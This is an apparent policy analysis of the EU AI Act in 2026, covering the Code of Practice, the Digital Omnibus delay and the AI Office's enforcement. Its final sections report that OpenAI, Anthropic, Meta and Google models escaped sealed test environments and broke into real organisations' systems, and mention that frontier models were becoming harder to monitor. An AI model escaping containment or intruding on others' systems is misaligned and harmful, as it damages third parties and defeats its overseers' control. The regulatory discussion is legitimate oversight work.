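| Copyright | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Also handle complaints and prevent infringing output |
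| Responsibility | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Also assign four risk roles and give them resources |

Meta's claim fails for serious-incident reporting. A duty to report without undue delay needs some deadline in practice, and most of the Code's deadlines follow existing ones in the Act. Article 73 sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents with high-risk AI systems, and the Code uses the same numbers for similar harms.

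Meta has a better case on outside evaluators. Lawmakers mention internal or independent external testing in the Act's recitals, which suggests that a company may choose between them. The Code requires outside evaluators for most models. This requirement is reasonable because a company has an interest in finding its own model safe, but the Code's drafters added it themselves.

Article 53 supports some of the Code's copyright rules better than others. It requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, including the rules on opt-outs. A model that reproduces a protected song can infringe that law, so it is reasonable to expect the policy to cover output. The article provides a less clear basis for requiring a complaints procedure.

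The rules on responsibility support Meta's other complaint, about legal uncertainty. Besides assigning the four roles, signatories must give the people in charge enough staff, money, information and computing power. In its October 2026 analysis of these rules, the European Commission acknowledged that the part on assigning responsibilities needed the most clarification. The idea does have a basis in the Act, whose recitals give accountability and governance processes as examples of how to manage systemic risk.

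Meta was therefore right that some measures go further than the articles, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration. The Code's description of itself is also inaccurate. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, it is meant as guidance that creates no new obligations and imposes no "additional burdens", but having to find and brief outside evaluators is an additional burden for a company.

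The complaint about uncertainty is also weak because a company that refuses the Code is left with the Act, which is even vaguer. Meta has to work out for itself what "adequate" cybersecurity means and how many days it has to report an incident. Refusing did leave it free to argue for its own answers, in court if necessary, without having promised anything more specific. That is a sensible reason for a company with many lawyers to stay out.

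The drafters could ask for more than the Act requires because signing the Code is voluntary. Meta's objection would become much more serious if the AI Office held non-signatories to every measure in the Code, which it might do, judging by Mätzler's account of what the Office expects.

### Does a long list of signatories mean the Code is weak?

Unlike Meta, some critics conclude that the Code cannot require much, because nearly every large Western developer was willing to sign it. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati's argument that companies used their signatures as a bargaining chip supports this view, and companies did win real concessions during the drafting.

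Companies must comply with the same law whether or not they sign the Code. A company that found the Code burdensome might still sign if it expected an argument with the AI Office to be worse. The number of signatories is therefore better evidence of how companies saw the alternative than of how strict the Code is.

Signatories agreed to give the AI Office their full safety policies and a detailed report on each model, and to let independent researchers test model versions with few safeguards. They also promised to hold back any model that failed their own risk criteria. The low scores in Lily Stelling and her colleagues' review of safety frameworks suggest that these commitments went well beyond most signatories' earlier written policies.

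The refusals are also evidence that the Code imposed real requirements. If the Code had required nothing, Meta would have had little reason to accept the bad publicity of rejecting it, and xAI could have signed all three chapters.

However, companies bear these costs only if they keep their promises. They signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and some were slow to meet even the Act's requirements, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

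In November 2026 three think tanks and campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised the same problem in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports their argument that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a company used and what its tests found. Without such checks, a company could sign the Code, report that all was well and do little of what it had agreed to.

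## The Digital Omnibus: proposals to delay and simplify

In early July 2025, while model developers were deciding whether to sign the Code, nearly 50 of Europe's largest companies asked for a two-year pause to the Act, Dawn reported. They included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing computer chips. Their chief executives argued that the EU's complex rules endangered Europe's ambitions in AI.

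The Commission publicly refused that month, and model providers' duties began on 2 August as planned. But on 19 November 2025 it proposed delaying another part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. It called the proposal the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a single law that amends many provisions at once.

### Why the Commission changed course

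Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had made the economic argument for simplification in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to a European Union research briefing from March 2026, he argued that accumulated regulation raises companies' costs and makes it harder for them to enter markets. He recommended simplifying EU law, especially for small and medium-sized companies. In October 2025 the heads of national governments asked the Commission for "ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law.

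Draghi's argument concerns EU law as a whole, so it supports general simplification better than it supports delaying any particular rule. Researchers disagree about the AI Act's effect on innovation. The briefing cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some of the Act's transparency requirements may hold innovation back, and Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who expect the Act to increase public trust and legal clarity.

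The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites delays in preparing for the Act's rules on high-risk systems as its main justification. European standards bodies had not finished translating the requirements for these systems, such as accuracy and robustness, into technical standards that engineers can measure. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise the systems and the organisations that would certify them.

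The influence of American pressure is harder to judge. In April 2025, when the US government objected to the draft Code, it also asked the EU to pause the whole Act. Uuk reported in October 2026 that the US government opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it slows innovation, and that President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

But the Omnibus is a poor match for American interests. The Commission left the model rules unchanged, though they burden American developers most, and asked for more power over those developers' chatbots. The delay helps a much wider group of companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European. Trade tension may have made the Commission more willing to simplify its digital laws in general, but pressure from European industry and the missing standards explain this package better.

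### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other help with compliance. Once it issued a decision confirming that enough help was available, the rules would apply after six months to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and after twelve months to AI built into products such as medical devices. If no decision came, the rules would still apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

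The Commission also proposed to:

- give the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on their developers' own models;
- end companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, and have public authorities encourage training instead;
- stop requiring companies to register a system when they decide that it is not high-risk despite its area of use;
- extend some of the relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones.

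The Commission estimated that the package would save €297 million to €433 million. According to the European Union briefing, ending the duty to ensure staff AI literacy would save €222.75 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules, the best-known part of the package.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that normally accompanies a major proposal. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. This justification was weak, because the EU could have set fixed dates, chosen a shorter delay, or started the duties on time and postponed the fines. The legislators ultimately chose a different mechanism from the Commission's.

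### From proposal to law

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Legislators were expected to reach a deal in late April, but they still disagreed about Annex I, the list of product safety laws used to determine which products containing AI can count as high-risk. Business associations had asked for the AI requirements for these products to move into each sector's own law, to avoid overlapping duties.

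The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* that negotiators reached a provisional agreement in early May. Industry got what it wanted on machinery, and the Commission must now write the AI requirements into the machinery law. Other products, including medical devices, stayed under the AI Act, but the Commission must remove duplicate requirements by August 2027.

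Formal approval took another two months:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors confirm the deal |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the text |
| 29 June | The Council gives final approval |
| 8 July | The presidents of Parliament and the Council sign |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July | Entry into force |

The first three dates come from the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The published law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

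The Omnibus took effect six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. If the talks had failed, companies would have faced those rules without finished standards and, in some countries, without an authority to ask for advice. The deadline gave every negotiator a reason to settle and left little time to raise new subjects.

### The old and new dates

William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) and Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* list the original dates beside the proposed ones. The final text differs from both.

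| Rules | Original Act | Proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
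| Marking, systems already on the market by then | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Duties for models from before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | No change |

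The legislators replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with two fixed dates, which were the latest the Commission had proposed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that standards for hiring software were ready, the rules would have applied from 1 April 2027 under its proposal. Under the final text, companies have until December 2027 regardless of when the standards are ready, but everyone knows the date in advance. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, had asked for these two fixed dates.

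CCIA Europe was less successful on the requirement that providers of generative AI mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It wanted a one-year grace period for existing systems. The Commission proposed six months, and the legislators allowed four months.

The delay also increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply. Systems that are on the market before the rules apply don't have to meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without complying. Under the original timetable, it would have had to release the tool before August 2026 to get the same treatment. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. AI products change quickly, so few may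 stay the same for long, but the rule gives companies a reason to release early and avoid major redesigns.

### Which systems the AI Office now supervises

The original Act already gave the AI Office some power over systems built on their developers' own models. The European Parliament and Council have made that responsibility exclusive and extended it to systems inside very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The Commission's proposal required the model and the system to have the same provider, so a corporate group might have avoided the AI Office's oversight by putting them in separate subsidiaries. The final text also covers models and systems from different companies in the same group.

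| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, built by OpenAI on its own model | AI Office |
| Hiring software that another company builds on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| A chatbot that a subsidiary builds on its parent company's model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network, whoever made the model | AI Office |
| A bank's own loan-scoring system, built on its own model | National authority |
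| AI in a medical device, built on the manufacturer's own model | National authority |

Other exceptions cover critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. National authorities also remain responsible for independent users of a system, such as an employer who uses ChatGPT to rank applicants.

A single supervisor makes sense for a chatbot and the model inside it, because the same engineers often work on both and the same test results may be relevant to both. The drawback is that a national authority that sees harm from one of these chatbots can no longer act alone. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the Office must answer within four months. The Office may decline to act, but it must explain why.

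### Inspections and daily penalties

The Commission proposed to define most of the AI Office's powers over AI systems itself, in a later measure, but the legislators wrote them into the law. The AI Office can order a company to hand over information, explain its system and keep documents. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it.

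If a company offers to change its practices, the AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks the promise. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company ignores an order. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, that is up to €13.7 million a day. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

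The AI Office has no equivalent power to inspect premises or charge daily penalties when it investigates a model, because the legislators did not amend the articles on model enforcement. Officials could therefore enter a developer's European office to investigate its chatbot but not the model on which the chatbot runs. This separation may matter less in practice, because the AI Office is allowed to use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, which appears to include the model rules. But most of the largest developers keep their important engineering teams outside the EU, where the AI Office cannot carry out inspections.

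Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the AI Office can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules against AI systems. The newest ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, concerns child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The ban covers tools sold for that purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, both of which a developer does while making the model. A developer with a popular image generator therefore has a new reason to change its model, even though the ban formally applies to systems rather than models. The maximum fine is also more than twice the maximum for breaching the model rules.

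### More work for the same office

The European Commission wanted 53 people for the AI Office's new tasks. It said it could move 15 from elsewhere, while the other 38 would fill additional posts that depended on the 2027 budget. The new tasks include handling complaints, examining source code where necessary and running the regulatory sandbox planned for 2028. The AI Office is also responsible for certifying the few systems under its supervision that need an outside assessment, but the law requires it to delegate that work to specialised organisations, and the provider pays for it.

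The legislators added that the AI Office must have "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". A recital is more specific, mentioning a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise, but it is not binding. Nobody could use either provision to force the Commission to hire a given number of engineers, although members of Parliament can cite both when they negotiate the budget.

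Until the new posts exist, every chatbot case takes staff time away from supervising models, which may be the Omnibus's largest practical effect on the model rules.

### Codes of practice stay voluntary

Until July 2026, the Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU, as Nemitz and Oueslati had wanted. The legislators removed this power, reasoning that codes need no formal approval because they have limited legal effect and do not bring a presumption of conformity.

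The change removes a threat the Commission could have used against companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. It also settles the part of the European Ombudswoman's inquiry about general validity.

Little changes for signatories. They can still rely on the Code as long as the Commission considers it adequate, and the Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its aims. The Commission also keeps its separate power to write common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. But this would now be its only way to impose binding details on every provider, and it is much less likely to declare its own Code inadequate than it would have been to approve it.

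### Smaller companies and model developers

The Omnibus extends relief to small mid-caps, companies with fewer than 750 employees that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. They can use simpler documentation for high-risk systems and adapt their quality management to their size. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, their maximum fine is now the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount, whereas larger companies face the higher of the two.

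This relief does not apply to the model rules. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €3 million, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. For breaking the model rules, the maximum would be €15 million, because Article 101 still uses the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million. The Commission must set a proportionate fine and would be unlikely to go near that limit, but the package, which was meant to help growing companies, did not lower it for young European model developers.

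Two other amendments concern model developers directly. The first changes the rule that a company making a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. The legislators explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. Free and open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

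This duty could be substantial, because a hiring software company could insist that the developer of its model provide test results and technical access, whereas Article 53 entitles it only to standard documentation. Developers of downloadable models may find the duty awkward, because they often don't know who uses their models. But the duty is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so it won't apply until that chapter's delayed rules do.

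The second amendment lets model developers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The Commission had proposed allowing this where "necessary and proportionate", but after Europe's data protection authorities asked for strict limits, the legislators allowed it only where strictly necessary. The amendment doesn't require developers to look for bias.

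### Did the model duties survive intact?

The claim that the package did not change the model rules is right as far as the wording of the law goes. The final text amends none of the articles that define models with systemic risk, set providers' duties or empower the Commission to investigate and fine providers. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported on 2 August.

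The delay affects how the rules for general-purpose models work in practice. A company that builds hiring software now has until December 2027 to meet most of its own obligations, so it has less reason to press its model supplier for good documentation. The AI Office can still demand better documentation, but it has lost the help of thousands of customers who would have had a legal need to complain.

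The contrast between models and systems also has a political explanation. Only a few dozen companies develop the most capable models, and by November 2025 many of them had already signed the Code and begun to comply. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, including some of those that asked for a pause. Reopening the model rules would have done little for most European businesses and caused a dispute over the most closely watched part of the Act. The companies that asked for a two-year delay got 16 months for systems in sensitive areas, 12 months for AI in products, and no delay for models.

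### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot meet duties that nobody has made precise. The problem is most serious for AI in products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Without standards for the AI requirements, the manufacturer needs an outside body to certify the product. If governments have not yet approved enough of these bodies, the manufacturer may be unable to sell even a safe product legally.

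This argument is much weaker for hiring and credit software, although these systems received the longer delay. Except for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, companies assess their own high-risk systems in the sensitive areas and need no certificate. They may have to guess what level of accuracy is enough, which is costly and uncertain, but they can still put their systems on the market.

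To address the shortage of certifiers, the legislators also allowed bodies that already certify products under other EU laws to assess AI requirements until January 2028 while their applications for approval are pending. The Commission could also have written common specifications in place of the missing standards. Supporters of the delay can fairly answer that detailed specifications take time to write and that hasty ones might have been worse than none.

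The duties for providers of general-purpose models started on time, even though the Code was late and there was no harmonised standard, but no one could fine a provider for the first year. The EU could have treated hiring and credit software the same way, which would have given companies time to learn the rules while still requiring them to try to comply. This would have suited AI in products less well, because companies would still have lacked the certificates they need. The approach also carries a risk, since the largest model developers published no training summaries until the fines drew near.

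Opponents say that the delay rewards lateness, because the EU moved the deadlines after the Commission, the standards bodies and the governments missed theirs. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early for no benefit, and next time they may wait. One reply is that companies should not suffer for delays they did not cause, but the people whom the rules protect did not cause them either. For example, a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will have fewer rights because officials and engineers were late in 2025.

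The fixed dates address part of this objection. Under the Commission's proposal, slow work on standards would have postponed the rules, though not past a final date. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, so some companies would have had a reason to let the work drag on. The final text removes that incentive if people believe the new dates will hold.

Before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission not to reopen the Act at all, fearing that one round of changes would lead to more. The first round did not go entirely as they feared. Legislators kept a shorter form of registration for systems that companies consider not high-risk, and a weaker version of the duty on staff knowledge. They also made the Act stricter by adding a ban on sexual images.

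### Pressure for another round

Some critics want the next round to go further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gained the EU time. In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the Omnibus did not fix this. This lends some support to the opponents' prediction, because people who asked for simpler rules and are not satisfied with a delay can campaign against the new deadline.

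The Commission has already started a wider review, the digital fitness check, which examines the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. Its public consultation closed in March 2026. The review could lead to proposals on any part of the AI Act, including Chapter V.

In the autumn of 2026, however, the most prominent demands were for more control over models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories of the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk described in November asked the Commission to be ready to escalate from requests for information to model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, which would have made it difficult to propose weaker rules for the models behind those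 agents.

The Commission can narrow the model rules without another omnibus, because the legislators left in place its power to raise the compute threshold by delegated act.

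## Supervision and enforcement since August 2025

The Commission's powers over model providers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. In the two weeks before that, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. By early December the Commission had sent questions to dozens of companies but had not announced a formal proceeding or fine against any of them.

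### From a question to a fine

The Act gives the AI Office several ways to put pressure on a company:

| Step | Article | When the Commission can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | 91 to 93 | Before a request or an order, if it chooses |
| Request for information | 91 | When it needs the information to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
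| Order to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | After it has sent its preliminary findings and heard the company |

The Act attaches no fine to an unhelpful answer in a structured dialogue between the AI Office and a company, but a wrong, incomplete or misleading reply to a request for information can bring fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state those fines, its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if a third of the panel's members agree, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but the AI Office can refuse.

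artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. If the purpose is to check compliance, the Office must first have tried to get the information by asking for it.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To order a company to reduce such a risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, and it can restrict or withdraw a model.

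A company can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

### The procedural rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and proceedings work. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

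Under the access rules, the Commission can demand a model's parameters and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could see which questions the testers ask and train its next model to do well on them.

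When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider in at least the past 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. Excluding everyone who has had one would leave few candidates, because many qualified evaluators have. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

The Commission can use all its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, a step that means it is considering a fine. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look suggests a breach. The Act's articles on models do not mention such interim measures, so a company might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power.

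The company has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file if they keep it confidential.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A breach from the autumn of 2026 could in theory lead to a fine in 2036. The long period helps a small office that cannot pursue every case at once, though the model would be obsolete by then.

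The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the Commission's approach. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for giving companies and the Commission more legal certainty.

### The year without fines

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. During that year, it promised to treat companies that signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, and to help them comply fully.

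Mätzler described supervision in that year as "very cooperative". An AI Office official sounded less satisfied with the companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information and had held back even the mandatory summary of training data.

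The lenient year therefore most helped the companies with the most to disclose. It also gave the AI Office regular contact with them, which proved useful in July when their models escaped. But companies could decide what to share, and the official's complaint suggests that large developers volunteered little that they preferred to keep private.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, it was expected to prioritise safety and security, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*. The AI Office's first requests, sent on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, covered safety and security but also how the companies train their models, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers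 of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The AI Act is stricter, because Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a company for failing to comply with a request.

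Officials then began to threaten stronger measures in public. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. Regnier was warning about what the law permits, and the Commission had not announced an evaluation that might support a recall.

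In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Under Article 92, documents that a company volunteers do not count as answers to a formal request, so the Office had to ask formally before it could test a model for compliance.

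*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the first requests to the scientific panel on 9 October. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the incidents because several safeguards in the companies' frameworks depend on people or software being able to follow what a model is doing.

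*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced a model evaluation, an order, formal proceedings or a fine under the model rules.

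Confidentiality may explain some of this lack of news. The Commission must protect business secrets in its files, and it does not have to announce a request, a dialogue or an evaluation. It could be testing a model now without outsiders knowing, and a dialogue that led a company to change its practice might never become public. A fine would be much harder to hide, because a large company would probably have to tell its investors and could challenge the decision in court. The lack of news is therefore good evidence that the Commission has not fined anyone, but weak evidence that it has not evaluated a model.

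### Grok and the law the Commission chose

Around the turn of 2026, users had xAI's chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. Many of these images appeared on X, the social network in the same corporate group. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The AI Act would have been of little use at the time, because the Commission could not yet investigate or fine a model provider and the Act did not ban tools that make such images. The Digital Services Act already allowed the Commission to investigate and fine X, which, as a very large platform, must assess and reduce the risks that its features create, including the spread of illegal content. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage in the AI Act's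 rules for models.

Even with full powers, the AI Office would have had a difficult case against xAI under the model rules. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the chapter lets a company conclude that sexual images made without consent are not a systemic risk. The AI Office would have had to prove that conclusion wrong.

The platform law is also limited, because it applies to X and not to the model. If another developer had sold the same image tool through a small website, the Commission could not have used its powers over very large platforms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban that closes much of this gap. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to such tools wherever people use them in the EU, with a maximum fine of 7% of turnover for most companies. The AI Office also now supervises AI systems inside very large platforms,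 so it could handle a similar scandal itself.

This would not necessarily be faster. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

### Access to Mythos

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in spring 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said such models worried the Commission because AI can produce a working attack in minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market. The AI Office had good reason to examine Mythos, but it had no power to demand access until August.

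Sharecast News (2026) reported that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and that talks about access were still at an early stage. Meanwhile, OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic did offer ENISA access.

The offer of access to ENISA did not in itself give the AI Office access. ENISA helps governments and companies defend their systems, so it would mainly want to know which flaws the model could find, whereas the AI Office needs to know whether Anthropic's tests and safeguards were good enough. The AI Office may have learned this from Anthropic's Model Report, if Anthropic had to submit one, but those reports are confidential. Public sources show that access was offered and that a series of meetings took place, but not that the AI Office tested the model.

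Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model like Mythos if the model is on the EU market. A model can be on the market even if only a few customers have it and none of them pays. But a developer that didn't give its model to anyone in the EU, and kept it out of products sold there, could argue that the AI Office had no right to access it.

Restricting the release of a dangerous model is often the responsible choice, but developers have an incentive to restrict it to customers outside Europe, because doing so could put the model beyond the AI Office's reach.

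### The break-ins during tests

According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had left a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

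Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The Act's definition, in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. The known facts fit them poorly:

| Harm in the Act's definition | Did the break-ins cause it? |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Nothing public suggests so |
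| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing public suggests so |
| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if a model reached personal data that EU law protects |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Depends on the damage to the organisations' systems |

The entry on fundamental rights is the most promising for the AI Office, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. To rely on it, the Office would need to know what data the models reached and whose it was. This may be one reason it asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

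The Code is a better fit because it also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A model that breaks into another company's systems has caused a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, although its developer could still dispute whether the breach was serious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to this rule when they signed the Code. Meta did not sign, so it could rely on the Act's narrower definition and argue that it had nothing to report. This may be the largest practical difference so far between signing and refusing to sign.

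#### Does the Act cover tests?

Another possible defence for companies is Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covered the incidents, since they happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

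The exclusion depends partly on which model a company was testing. OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was not testing it before release and would find it hard to use the exclusion for that model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which of the models involved are available in the EU.

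The unreleased model is a harder case for the AI Office, as are internal models in general. The Office would have a good argument only if the model shared a training run with one on the market or later reached the market.

The exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins do not fall under this exception, even though the models acted on real systems, because the Act uses the term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and a company that believed its test was sealed had not planned such a trial. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines the exemptions for scientific and product-oriented research and warns researchers that the Act can still apply to their work.

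The Commission's better argument is probably about models that customers were already using. If a company's containment failed during a test, the company may also have misjudged what those models could do. The AI Office could then investigate the risk assessment for those models, using the test as evidence, without having to regulate the test itself.

#### Did the companies report them?

According to Foo (2026), an official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public, and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". Euractiv also links to one of its own reports, and the web address of that report indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act.

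Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from "a company blog post". The official was better placed than Benifei to know what the companies had told the Commission. Benifei's complaint may still fairly describe what Parliament and the public knew, because nobody has to publish incident reports.

Telling officials about an incident may not be enough to meet the duty, because the Code sets a deadline for reports and specifies what they must contain. Neither the dates nor the contents of the two notifications are public, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies met these requirements. There is no comparable public statement that Meta or Google informed the AI Office before or after their disclosures.

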